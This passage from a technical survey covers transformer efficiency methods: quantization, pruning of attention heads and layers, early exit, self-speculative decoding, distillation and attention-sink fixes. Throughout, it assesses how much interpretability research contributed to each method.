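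Developers have also begun to prepare models for low precision during training. In quantization-aware training, the software rounds the weights or activations in each forward pass, as they will be rounded in use, but updates the full-precision weights as if the rounding had not happened. The model therefore learns weights that work well after rounding. Bondarenko and colleagues had already tested this on BERT with 4-bit weights, where the GLUE average was 72.31 after plain quantization and 82.95 after quantization-aware training. Lin and colleagues argued in 2023 that the method was too expensive for large language models. In April 2025, Google released versions of its Gemma 3 models trained this way, and OpenAI has also done something similar for gpt-oss.

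Changing the number format can also reduce the problem. Dettmers and colleagues expected 8-bit floating-point numbers to work better than 8-bit integers, but no graphics card supported them in 2022. A common version has 5 bits for the exponent and 2 for the fraction, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. The gap is about 0.002 near 0.01, 0.25 near 1 and 8 near 60. One large value therefore no longer causes the small ones to be rounded to zero. NVIDIA's newer data-centre cards support such formats, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, largely in 8-bit floating point. This progress came from hardware and did not require knowing where the outliers are.

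### Whether this is interpretability

Engineers routinely run sample data through a network and record the range of its activations before quantizing it. They did this for image models before anyone quantized a large language model, and few would call it interpretability. The work on outliers goes further and counts as interpretability under the broad definition, because it produced findings about a network's internals. Researchers found that the same dimensions are large for nearly every token, that removing them ruins the model, and that they influence attention. The last two findings rest on interventions or on tracing an effect from one layer to the next.

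Quantization engineers mostly made these findings themselves. Kovaleva and colleagues published first and were not interested in quantization, but Bondarenko and colleagues found the outliers by looking for the activations that degraded their 8-bit model. Anyone trying to quantize a transformer would have run into the same problem, so the field would probably have discovered outlier features without interpretability researchers. The engineers did, however, find them with an interpretability technique, a kind of ablation.

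LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant are direct uses of the outlier finding, because both rely on the outliers being confined to fixed dimensions. SmoothQuant's rescaling resembles earlier methods that equalized the weights of image networks, and the finding showed why a fixed set of factors would work here. AWQ is also a direct use in a broad sense, since it chooses weights based on measured activations, but it doesn't depend on an explanation of what those activations do.

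CushionCache and *Quantizable Transformers* are both direct uses of interpretability findings, because they depend on more than activation statistics. CushionCache relies on a link between attention sinks and outliers. *Quantizable Transformers* introduced clipped softmax in response to a proposed mechanism, in which attention heads learn to make little or no update to the representation. It also comes closest to counting as a use of interpretability in the narrow sense.

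QuaRot is better classed as a case of stated inspiration. Ashkboos and colleagues name outlier features as the problem, but the rotation comes from QuIP, an earlier method that used it to make weights easier to round. The rotation would work the same if the outliers were in other dimensions or moved from token to token. SpinQuant belongs in the same class because it learns its rotations by optimizing the quantized model and doesn't use any finding about particular dimensions.

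## Removing attention heads and layers

Engineers can also shrink a model by pruning it, which means removing parts of it. Deleting scattered weights puts zeros in the matrices but doesn't change their shape, so ordinary chips multiply them no faster. Engineers therefore often remove whole attention heads, neurons or layers, which is called structured pruning. To do this well, they have to know which parts they can remove without hurting the model's performance much.

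### Translation heads with recognizable jobs

In a translation model, an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, 2019) studied models whose encoder has 48 attention heads, eight in each of six layers. They traced predictions backwards through the network to divide the credit for them among the heads. In each layer, a few heads received much more credit than the others.

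The researchers identified three roles among these heads. Positional heads put their largest weight on the previous or next token at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads connected grammatically related words. In one English–Russian model, the best head for linking verbs to their objects was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for always guessing the most common distance between the two words. The third role belonged to one head in the first layer, which pointed to rare words.

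They then pruned the model as follows.

1. Multiply the output of each head by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the sentence.
2. Add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the expected number of open gates.
3. Continue training the finished model. The gates take random values during this phase, with extra probability on exactly 0 and exactly 1, so that training can adjust them smoothly. In practice nearly every gate ends up almost always open or almost always closed.
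4. Remove the heads whose gates have closed.

A larger penalty removes more heads. On a standard translation dataset, the encoder kept 10 of its 48 heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a score out of 100 for the overlap with human translations. On film and television subtitles, it kept 4 heads and lost 0.25 points.

The pruning procedure doesn't use the three roles, but the heads that filled them were the last to be removed. With 17 heads left, the encoder still had heads for all three. With fewer, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track grammar as well. An engineer therefore couldn't have used a list of roles from the full model to decide exactly which heads to keep. The role analysis explained why so few heads are enough, but it didn't improve the pruned model. RazorAttention, by contrast, chooses heads by function, protecting the caches of induction heads.

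### Scoring heads by their gradient

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, ranked heads without asking what they do. Their score for head h is

I(h) = average over texts of | A(h) · ∂L/∂A(h) |

where A(h) is the head's output and L is the model's loss. The gradient ∂L/∂A(h) tells how the loss reacts to a small change in the output, so the product estimates how much the loss would change if the head disappeared. The absolute value matters because a head that lowers the loss by 0.5 on one text and raises it by 0.5 on another would otherwise score zero. The researchers normalized the scores within each layer and removed the lowest-scoring heads, 10% of the total at a time.

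"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" (Michel et al., 2019) showed that about 20% of the heads in a large translation model and 40% in BERT could be removed without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply beyond those levels. Removing half of BERT's heads made it 17.5% faster on batches of 16 or more texts, but only 1.9% faster on single texts.

These shares are much smaller than Voita's, probably because Michel and colleagues didn't retrain the model and pruned all types of attention. Attention from the decoder to the source sentence was the most sensitive to pruning. Leaving only one head in its last layer lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

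Removing components one at a time underestimates how much a model needs them as a group. Of the 96 encoder heads in the translation model, only 8 changed the BLEU score significantly when the researchers removed them individually, and removing 4 of those raised the score. Removing the other 88 together would still ruin the model, because one head can compensate for the loss of another. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name-copying heads in the circuit behind the "Mary and John" sentence, backup heads that normally contribute little copied the names instead.

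Theoretical work offers reasons why models can have spare heads. In the toy model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a model with H heads learns a task with F hidden features, and about H − F heads can be removed without much loss, leaving roughly one per feature. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) derives both head specialization and safe pruning from the limit on how many relations a head's keys can distinguish.

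### Layers that barely turn the residual stream

A layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a layer whose output is small compared with the stream should be easy to remove. If the stream vector for a token is (1, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1), the vector turns by 45 degrees. If the vector has grown to (10, 0) when a later layer adds the same (0, 1), it turns by less than 6 degrees, and the next layer receives nearly the same input with or without that addition.

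Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, measured this turn as an angular distance, which is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1 for opposite ones:

d = (1/π) · arccos(cosine similarity)

In the example, d is 0.25 for the early layer and 0.03 for the later one. To remove n layers, the researchers compared the stream before and after every run of n consecutive layers, averaged d over many texts, and deleted the run with the smallest average. They then repaired the model with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of fine-tuning that keeps the model in 4 bits and trains only small added matrices. The repair used 164 or 328 million tokens of web text and a single 40 GB graphics card.

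Distances were smallest among the deeper layers, except for the last one. As layers were removed, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test stayed nearly flat, then dropped sharply to the level of guessing. The drop came after 45–55% of the layers had been removed in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models.

Measuring the distances added little once the model had been fine-tuned. A simpler rule, which deletes the deepest layers except the last, worked badly without fine-tuning but nearly matched the distance-based method with it. An engineer who plans to fine-tune anyway can therefore skip the measurement, though the researchers thought of the simpler rule only after seeing the distances.

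Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) published a similar method in *ShortGPT* the same month. They scored each layer by its Block Influence, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output, averaged over all tokens. They then deleted the lowest-scoring layers, wherever they were in the network, without fine-tuning. The table shows the results on Llama 2, including an average over 13 tests.

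| Test | 7B, all 32 layers | 7B, 9 layers removed | 13B, all 40 layers | 13B, 10 layers removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 45.39 | 43.96 | 55.00 | 54.69 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 71.26 | 53.02 | 74.78 | 66.64 |
| CHID (Chinese idioms) | 41.66 | 24.68 | 47.35 | 36.61 |
| XSum (summarization) | 19.40 | 0.67 | 23.45 | 17.59 |
| Average | 47.78 | 41.24 | 55.14 | 50.53 |

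The smaller model kept 86% of its average score, compared with 80% for the best rival method, LaCo, which merges layers. Men and colleagues also replaced the missing layers with small feed-forward modules and retrained the model, which raised the average score to 43.16 but the XSum score only to 4.89. Removing layers also worked on Mamba, which kept 90% of its score without a quarter of its layers. It worked less well on RWKV, another model without standard attention, which kept 73%.

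### What the pruned models lose

MMLU understates how much removing layers harms a model. When Men and colleagues removed nine layers from a 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B, its MMLU score went from 43.17 to 43.35, but its perplexity rose from 8.03 to 40.78. A user would notice the difference in the model's writing, and the model generated text only 1.19 times faster.

Gromov and colleagues found the same difference between loss and benchmark scores. With fine-tuning, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily with every layer they removed. Scores on HellaSwag and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell as soon as they removed any layers.

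The two teams explain the losses differently. Men and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulate when a model writes a long answer. Gromov and colleagues tested this by having Llama-2-70B reason step by step before answering MMLU questions, and its accuracy still held up under pruning. They conclude that deep layers matter less for recalling knowledge than for reasoning. The HellaSwag results support them, since accuracy falls in both studies even though the test is multiple-choice and gives errors no chance to accumulate. But one maths test and one common-sense test are weak evidence for a general difference in function between shallow and deep layers.

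*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that whether a layer is redundant depends on the sample text and the objective used to judge the damage from removing it, as well as on the model. A ranking of layers made for one purpose may then be wrong for another. According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a recent study of Llama and Qwen models found that the pattern of removable layers can change substantially with the objective. Engineers should therefore choose which layers to remove using text and tasks that resemble the model's intended work, and test the pruned model on other text and tasks.

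### Whether models use their depth

Part of the similarity between deep layers comes from the architecture. At the start of training, normalization before each block makes every layer add a vector of about the same length to the residual stream. Men and colleagues show that in an untrained model the stream's length grows with the square root of the number of layers, so each new layer changes its direction less. Training could offset this by making the weights of later layers larger, but most developers use weight decay, which discourages large weights. *Void in Language Models* (2025) describes a related explanation, the "Curse of Depth", in which normalization pushes deep layers towards copying their input. A small change in direction therefore doesn't prove that a layer does nothing useful.

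*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) investigated what the deep layers of Llama 3.1 70B do by skipping the model's layers one at a time on maths problems and measuring how much the contributions of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them a lot, and skipping one in the second half changed them much less.

For predicting the current token, however, layers in the second half mattered about as much as earlier ones. Skipping those layers only for earlier tokens barely changed the predictions for later tokens. Consistent with this, the logit lens showed the model's intermediate prediction starting to approach its final one around the middle of the network. The second half therefore seems to refine the next-token prediction without producing results that other layers or tokens reuse. This would explain why perplexity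 rises so quickly when engineers remove deep layers.

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use deeper layers to solve problems with more steps. They also trained linear maps between the layers of a shallow and a deep Qwen model, and each layer matched best with the one at the same relative depth. The deeper model appears to split the same computation into smaller steps across more layers.

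Later studies mostly agree. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same underuse across model sizes, training methods and tasks, although it describes its measures as somewhat unstable. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, have about the same effective depth as their base models. They seem to gain from writing more tokens rather than from deeper computation on each one. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found more mixed results. In a relational reasoning task, some models reached a plausible answer in earlier layers when the problem was easier, most clearly after training with fewer constraints.

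Developers still have reason to build deep models. Across 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper ones generally score better, even after accounting for other measures of size. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) estimates that the part of the loss that depth can reduce is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Going from 40 to 80 layers would halve that part, and going from 80 to 160 would help half as much. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) claims that extra layers do harm beyond a critical depth, which grows only as the 0.44th power of the width, so doubling the width would raise it by only about 36%. This claim rests on models of up to 7 billion weights and conflicts with the trend in the 132 open models, so it needs testing on larger models.

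### Attention residuals

One architectural answer replaces the residual stream's plain sum and lets each layer choose which earlier outputs to read. The team behind the Kimi models introduced it in 2026 as attention residuals. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer l as

input(l) = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ, with α = softmax over i of q(l) · RMSNorm(vᵢ)

where v₀ is the embedding, vᵢ is the output of layer i, and q(l) is a query that layer l learns during training. The layer can thus give a useful early output a large weight, however many layers have added to the stream since.

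The model has to keep all those outputs in memory. A version that uses less memory groups layers into blocks and stores only the sum of each block's outputs. In a model with 64 layers and blocks of 8, the last layer selects from 9 vectors instead of 64. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses this version in its final architecture, with each block spanning four transformer layers.

The choice may not be very selective. In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo and Cai (2026) report that the largest attention weight in deep layers was only about 0.2, so these layers mixed earlier states almost evenly. Their variant attends to the change each sublayer makes, and they report 1.7–8.2% better perplexity in models with 220 million to 7.6 billion parameters. However, they describe the original as attending to the accumulated stream, whereas in the formula above it already attends to individual layer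 outputs. Their gain may therefore not apply to the Kimi team's design.

### Pruning in production

NVIDIA uses pruning to produce families of models. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes how the company trains only the largest model from scratch, prunes it, and then retrains the smaller model to imitate the larger one. NVIDIA's engineers pruned Llama 3.1 8B into two models of about 4 billion weights, one with fewer layers and one with narrower layers, and the narrower one did better overall.

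Men and colleagues had found the opposite, that removing layers worked better than narrowing the model. They compared the methods without retraining, when deleting whole layers may do less damage than cutting into every layer. A narrower model that keeps all its layers may be easier to repair by retraining.

NVIDIA's engineers use simple scores to decide what to cut. They run sample text through the model and rank heads and neurons by the size of their outputs, and for layers they have also tried Block Influence. These scores measure the model's internals but don't require knowing what any head or neuron does. Retraining after the cuts matters at least as much as the scores. HellaSwag results fell sharply in both layer-pruning studies, but NVIDIA's 4-billion-weight model scored 75.0 on it in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), compared with 66.6 to 75.2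 for five other small models. NVIDIA extended the approach to hybrid models in *Minitron-SSM* (2025).

Voita and colleagues tested whether a smaller translation model trained from scratch could match a pruned one. Models with the same layout of heads, trained from random weights, scored 0.01 to 0.50 BLEU points below the pruned models, though the difference was often small. For large language models, the stronger argument for pruning is that it reuses existing training, even if the smaller design is no better than any other of its size. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, and Gromov and colleagues repaired their pruned versions with at most 328 million, less than 0.02% as many.

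### Crediting the findings

Interpretability deserves little credit for head pruning. Voita and colleagues adapted their gates from a method for pruning single weights, and the analysis of head roles is a later explanation of why a few heads are enough. The gradient score of Michel and colleagues is equivalent to a pruning method from 2017, but they say their ablations prompted them to apply it to heads.

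ShortGPT is a direct use of interpretability in the broad sense, because Men and colleagues measured how little some layers change the residual stream and then deleted those layers. Gromov and colleagues write in a footnote that work with the logit lens "strongly suggested" their idea, but they also name a separate line of reasoning about residual networks. The logit lens was therefore a stated inspiration, while their own distance measurements were a direct use. Researchers would probably have pruned layers anyway, since some were already training transformers to tolerate missing layers in 2019.

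These findings contributed less to NVIDIA's models, because the narrower model performed better and the engineers chose its parts by the size of activations. Their influence on attention residuals is harder to judge. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that the Kimi team wanted to address dilution, in which each layer's share of the residual stream shrinks as the stream grows. Interpretability researchers measured that effect in trained models, but it also follows from the way the architecture adds up its layers, so the more cautious judgment is that the team arrived at the idea independently. The model report *IQuest-Q1* (2026) cites both Csordás's study and the work on the Curse of Depth, but the citations alone don't show that either influenced the model's design.

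## Stopping early and training smaller copies

Pruning removes a layer for every token, even though some tokens are much easier to predict than others. After "the United States of", a 32-layer model hardly needs all its layers to predict "America". The model could stop early on such tokens and use all its layers on the hard ones. This saves time only if the model often reaches its final prediction well before the last layer, and the logit lens can show whether it does.

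### Reading a prediction before the last layer

A model's final vocabulary scores depend on the residual stream after any layer l as follows:

scores = Norm(h(l) + everything the later layers add) · U

The logit lens skips the later layers and computes Norm(h(l)) · U, where U is the model's final vocabulary matrix. In the original post, *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied it to a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top prediction was first "oreceptor" and only in later layers "oregressive". In most cases, the middle layers already had a rough answer, which the later layers refined.

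The lens fails on some other models, partly because it assumes that the later layers add nothing on average and that every layer represents information in the same way. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, correct for both by learning a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens = Norm(A · h(l) + b) · U

The tuned lens's A and b are trained to reproduce the model's own final prediction instead of the correct next token, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning information the model lacks. In models with up to 20 billion weights, the tuned lens's predictions improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer and had much lower perplexity than the logit lens's.

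How early a prediction settles depends on the token. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) examined Meta's LLaMA-7B as it answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The model's predictions for words like "was" and for phrases copied from the question hardly changed after the middle layers, but its predictions for the name and the year were still changing in the last few layers.

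Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, ran a similar test on the same model with one programming prompt. On average, a token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers, so even a perfect rule for stopping would save only about 26% of the computation. Even an easy token, the "for" that starts a loop, needed all 32. For another token, the model predicted "range" as early as layer 7, changed its prediction between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range". One prompt is a small sample, but the results suggest that early exit would save little computation in an ordinary model unless its training changes.

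### Exiting when the model is confident

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) did change the training. Its method, CALM, uses a version of Google's T5 with eight decoder layers.

1. Train the model with a loss at every decoder layer, so that each layer learns to predict the next token. Later layers count for more.
2. When generating, compute a confidence score after each layer. The best-performing score was the gap between the two highest token probabilities.
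3. If the score reaches a threshold, output the token. Otherwise, run the next layer.
4. Copy the hidden state from the exit layer to the skipped layers, because later tokens that go deeper will need keys and values there.

The researchers set the threshold by starting with a strict value and lowering it step by step. At each step they test on sample prompts whether the output stays close enough to the full model's, and they keep the last value that passes. This guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the average difference stays within a tolerance the user chooses.

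The fourth step works only if each skipped layer computes its own keys and values from the copied state. With a perfect exit rule, the model used 1.53 layers per token on average and scored 38.24 on a news-summarization test, against 38.32 for the full model. Copying the finished keys and values instead lowered the score to 23.02. With realistic exit rules, CALM made generation up to about three times faster, but at a stricter tolerance the speedup on summaries was only 1.41×.

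One of the confidence scores is based on an interpretability finding by Geva and colleagues that the top prediction often stops changing after some layer, which they called saturation. Schuster and colleagues tried to detect saturation from the cosine similarity between the hidden states of neighbouring layers, which ShortGPT later used to choose which layers to delete. But the top token can change even when the hidden state barely changes direction, and this score often did worse than giving every token the same reduced number of layers. At the stricter tolerance on summaries, it never stopped early, while the probability-gap score used 5.73 layers on average.

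Early exit is older than these findings. Researchers were adding exits to image networks by 2016, and Elbayad and colleagues published a translation model with early exits in 2020, months before the logit lens post. The general idea therefore arose independently of the findings. CALM's designers do name saturation as a motivation, but they say their architecture most closely follows Elbayad's.

### Drafting with the early layers and checking with the rest

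An early exit sometimes produces the wrong token. Speculative decoding, which two teams published in 2023, can catch these errors. A small, fast model drafts several tokens one at a time, and the large model then checks them all in a single pass. This saves time because a chip can process five known tokens almost as quickly as one. Elhoushi and colleagues use the large model's own first layers to draft the tokens, a method called self-speculative decoding, so there is no second model to store.

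To make the model predict well from its early layers, training skips layers at random, later ones more often, and adds a loss for predictions from intermediate layers. These predictions all use the same output matrix.

1. Run only the first few layers, apply the output matrix, and take the most likely token. Repeat until there are enough drafted tokens.
2. Run the drafted tokens together through the remaining layers, reusing the keys, values and states from the first step.
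3. Keep the drafted tokens up to the first one that differs from the full model's choice, and put the full model's token in its place. If they all match, add the full model's next token.
4. Start drafting again from there.

Suppose the model exits at layer 8 of 32 and drafts four tokens, each with a 0.8 probability of being accepted if the ones before it were. A cycle always yields at least one token, the full model's own, so the expected number is

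1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.36

Drafting takes 4 × 8 = 32 layer steps, as many as one full pass. The check takes about another full pass, because the last drafted token still has to go through the first eight layers. Two passes therefore produce 3.36 tokens, a gain of about 1.7×. Longer drafts don't necessarily help. With eight drafted tokens, a cycle would yield 4.33 tokens but take as much computation as three passes, and the gain would fall to 1.4×.

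The table shows Elhoushi and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B when it summarized news and drafted 12 tokens at a time. ROUGE-2 measures how many word pairs a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Method | Tokens per second | ROUGE-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 32 layers | 62.7 | 0.079 |
| Exit at layer 8, no check | 232.4 | 0.012 |
| Exit at layer 8, with check | 127.9 | 0.078 |

The summaries are useless without the check. The researchers report that generation with the check was 1.86× faster in average time per token, and that the model accepted 68.9% of the drafted tokens. The accepted tokens probably come in long runs, because drafting 12 at a time would be slower than ordinary generation if each token had an independent 68.9% chance of being accepted. Across models and tasks, the speed-ups ranged from 1.34× to 2.16×.

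The check reproduces the retrained model's output, which can be worse than the original model's. Llama-2-7B's scores fell only slightly on most tests, but Llama-3-8B's fell from 66.5 to 60.5 on MMLU and from 54.2 to 45.0 on the GSM8K maths problems, despite training on another 419 billion tokens. A rival method that skips middle layers while drafting needs no retraining. On Llama-2-13B, it gave a smaller speedup than LayerSkip on one summarization test (1.56× against 1.81×) and a larger one on another (1.48× against 1.34×).

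LayerSkip is another case of stated inspiration. The lens reading influenced it, since its designers give the 26% limit as their reason for changing the training and also cite the logit lens post. But random layer skipping, losses at intermediate layers and speculative decoding all came from earlier engineering work, and the training would push predictions into early layers whether or not ordinary models settle on a prediction early.

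### Serving many users at once

Servers process many users' texts together in a batch, so early exits save less time when tokens finish at different layers. If each token has a 90% chance of being done by layer 16, all the tokens in a batch of 32 are done by then only about 3% of the time. Otherwise, the chip has to run the later layers for the few remaining texts, which takes almost as long as running them for all 32. The server could fill the free places with other texts, but only if they are at the same layer at the same moment.

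CALM's confidence scores also add computation, because finding the two highest probabilities requires scoring the whole vocabulary after every layer. On summaries at the stricter tolerance, this more than doubled the number of arithmetic operations, even though the model ran fewer layers. CALM was still faster because the chip could compute the scores in parallel with the next layer.

A fixed exit layer, as in LayerSkip, keeps the batch together while drafting, but a separate small model can also draft the tokens. It needs its own memory and key-value cache, but it works with an unmodified large model and can use much less compute than running a quarter of that model. If drafting a token took a tenth of a full pass and the acceptance rate stayed at 0.8, drafting four tokens at a time would give an average of 3.36 tokens for the compute of 1.4 full passes, or 2.4 tokens per pass.

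The other option is a multi-token prediction head, a small module on top of the last layer that also guesses the token after next. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with one. The module reuses the large model's computation, so each guess takes little extra compute. If 80% of the guesses were right, each pass would yield 1.8 tokens on average. Both kinds of drafter save time because checking several tokens at once is faster than generating them one at a time. Neither depends on findings about where in the network a prediction stops changing.

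### Contrasting layers to get facts right

Chuang and colleagues use intermediate predictions to improve answers rather than to save time. Earlier interpretability work had suggested that models store facts in particular layers, often the later ones. If so, an early layer should favour answers that merely sound plausible, and comparing it with the last layer should show what the later layers added. Their method, DoLa, does the following for each new token.

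1. Apply the output matrix to a range of intermediate layers, as in the logit lens.
2. Choose the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one.
3. Discard every token with less than a tenth of the probability of the final layer's top choice.
4. Score each remaining token by log(final probability / earlier probability) and turn the scores back into probabilities.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State. In this invented example, the final layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.5 and Olympia 0.3, while the earlier layer gives them 0.5 and 0.05. The ratios of final to earlier probability are 1 for Seattle and 6 for Olympia, so the model correctly answers Olympia. The third step keeps the model from choosing a token just because its probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million.

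On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised one multiple-choice score from 19.2 to 32.1 for the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model and from 22.7 to 34.3 for the 65-billion-weight one. When the models wrote their own answers, some of the improvement came from refusing less often. The 33-billion-weight model's share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, but its combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 31.7% to 49.1% because refusals fell from 38.1% to 8.2%. Developers hadn't trained these early 2023 models to answer questions, so the gains may not carry over to current models.

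DoLa uses interpretability directly. Its subtraction comes from an earlier method that contrasts a large model with a small one, but contrasting two layers of the same model makes little sense unless the later layers add factual knowledge. The test results fit this idea, since contrasting with layers from the upper part of the network consistently worked best on TruthfulQA.

### Teaching a smaller model

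Early exit keeps the large model in memory. Distillation instead trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. In the simplest version, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities, which contain more information than the correct answer alone. The student can also learn to match the teacher's internal values.

Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *TinyBERT*, trained a student with 4 layers to imitate the 12-layer BERT. Each student layer copies every third teacher layer by minimizing two differences:

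attention loss = average over heads of MSE(A_student, A_teacher)

hidden-state loss = MSE(H_student · W, H_teacher)

MSE is the mean squared difference, A holds a head's scores before the softmax, and H holds the hidden states. The learned matrix W is needed because the student's vectors have 312 numbers and the teacher's have 768. The student also learns to match the teacher's embeddings and, in the last stage, its output.

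TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than BERT and 9.4 times faster. It averaged 77.0 on the GLUE language tests, compared with 79.5 for BERT and 70.2 for a model of TinyBERT's size trained without a teacher. The researchers then removed one training target at a time and measured the average score on four GLUE tests.

| Target removed | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75.6 |
| Embeddings | 74.1 |
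| Output probabilities | 73.5 |
| Hidden states | 72.9 |
| Attention scores | 71.0 |

TinyBERT trains a small student model to copy the attention patterns of a larger BERT model. Jiao and colleagues write that this part of the method was "inspired by the recent findings" of Clark and colleagues, who had shown that BERT's attention captures grammatical relations. But much of BERT's attention goes to the separator tokens, so the student also copies a lot that has little to do with grammar. The benefit might come simply from giving every layer a detailed target, and the method would work just as well in that case. The statement by Jiao and colleagues is therefore evidence that interpretability inspired TinyBERT, but not that the findings about grammar explain why it works.

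Wang, Wei and colleagues (2020), who cite the same work on BERT, found in *MiniLM* that copying one layer is enough. The student's last layer copies only the attention of the teacher's last layer and the similarities between that layer's value vectors. Both are tables with one row and one column per token, so the two models can have vectors of different lengths without an extra matrix to convert between them. With 66 million weights, MiniLM averaged 80.4 on eight language tests, compared with 81.5 for the teacher, 79.1 for a TinyBERT of the same size and 75.2 for DistilBERT, which mainly matches the teacher's outputs.

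These results don't settle whether matching internals is still worthwhile for today's large models. *LEAF* (2025), a distillation method for models that turn texts into vectors, implements TinyBERT's attention and hidden-state losses. It leaves out the output loss because such models don't predict tokens, so it can't be used to compare matching internals with matching outputs. It also notes that TinyBERT's attention loss requires the student and teacher to have the same number of heads.

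Matching attention also takes much more memory on long texts. TinyBERT's general training used sequences of up to 128 tokens, where 12 heads produce about 200,000 attention scores per layer. With 32 heads and 4,000 tokens, each layer produces 512 million scores, which take up about a gigabyte at 16 bits. Matching outputs avoids this and doesn't constrain the student's heads or layers, but the two models need a shared vocabulary.

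## Designing attention heads that can ignore everything

Engineers who serve or compress a finished model have to work around its attention sinks, but developers training a new model can try to prevent them by giving each head a way to contribute nothing, which ordinary softmax does not provide.

Developers have tried two kinds of change. One adds a token, or a constant inside the softmax, to absorb spare attention. The other keeps the softmax unchanged and multiplies the head's output by a learned number that can be close to zero.

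### Extra tokens without content

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In the summer of 2023, while Guangxuan Xiao was working on StreamingLLM as an intern at Meta, other researchers there found a similar problem in these models, which Darcet and colleagues described in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. According to MIT HAN Lab, the models used uninformative background patches as scratch space for their own computations, and those patches drew a lot of attention.

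When the model uses a patch of plain sky as scratch space, that patch no longer describes the sky well. This hardly matters for labelling the whole image, but it matters for dense prediction, in which the model must predict something about every patch, such as which object it belongs to or how far away it is. Darcet and colleagues added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the patches and discarded them after the last layer. The model then used the registers as scratch space, the artifacts disappeared from the background, and results on dense prediction improved. Registers take little extra computation, since four of them lengthen a sequence of 256 patches by 1.6%.

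Registers directly apply an interpretability finding, because there would be little reason to add empty tokens to an image without knowing that the model was already using low-information patches for internal computation.

Xiao and colleagues also applied their own finding directly, trying something similar for text. They trained two language models with 160 million weights each, identical except that one had a dedicated sink token at the start of every training sample. When run with StreamingLLM, that model needed only the sink token in its cache, while the ordinary model needed the first four tokens of the text. According to MIT HAN Lab, the model with the sink token also converged slightly better and did better on several language tests.

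A sink token gives the attention sink a fixed place but doesn't remove the sink. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with such a token, and it still developed massive activations. Heads also still need to be able to attend to the token, so the software must keep it in the cache however long the text becomes.

### A constant in the denominator

A head doesn't need a real token to attend to. Evan Miller, in a blog post called *Attention Is Off By One*, proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

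weight of token i = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

Here xᵢ is the head's score for token i. Since exp(0) is 1, this is the same as adding an imaginary token that always has a score of 0 and a value vector of zeros. The weights on the real tokens now sum to less than one, and the remaining weight falls on the imaginary token, which adds nothing to the head's output.

In the example from the first section, the scores for "the", "grey" and "cat" were 1, 2 and 0, and their exponentials added up to 11.11. With Miller's formula the denominator is 12.11, so the three words receive 92% of the attention instead of 100%. If every score were lower by 5, which would not change the weights in ordinary softmax, the exponentials would add up to only 0.075, and the three words would receive 7% of the attention. The head can therefore give almost no attention to any of the tokens by scoring them all low.

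Xiao and colleagues also trained a small model with this formula. It still needed several of the first tokens for stable streaming, so it had apparently developed sinks anyway. A likely reason is that the constant is the same for every head, so a head must push all its scores well below zero to ignore the text. Learning to favour the first token may be easier.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace the fixed constant with a learned one. Each head has its own number b, and the formula becomes

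weight of token i = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

With b = 0 this is Miller's version. With b = 3, exp(b) is about 20, and the three words in the example would together get only 36% of the attention at their original scores. Using one b per head adds very few parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 36 layers with 64 heads each for the larger model, so 2,304 of its 117 billion parameters are values of b.

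### What the constant does for sliding windows

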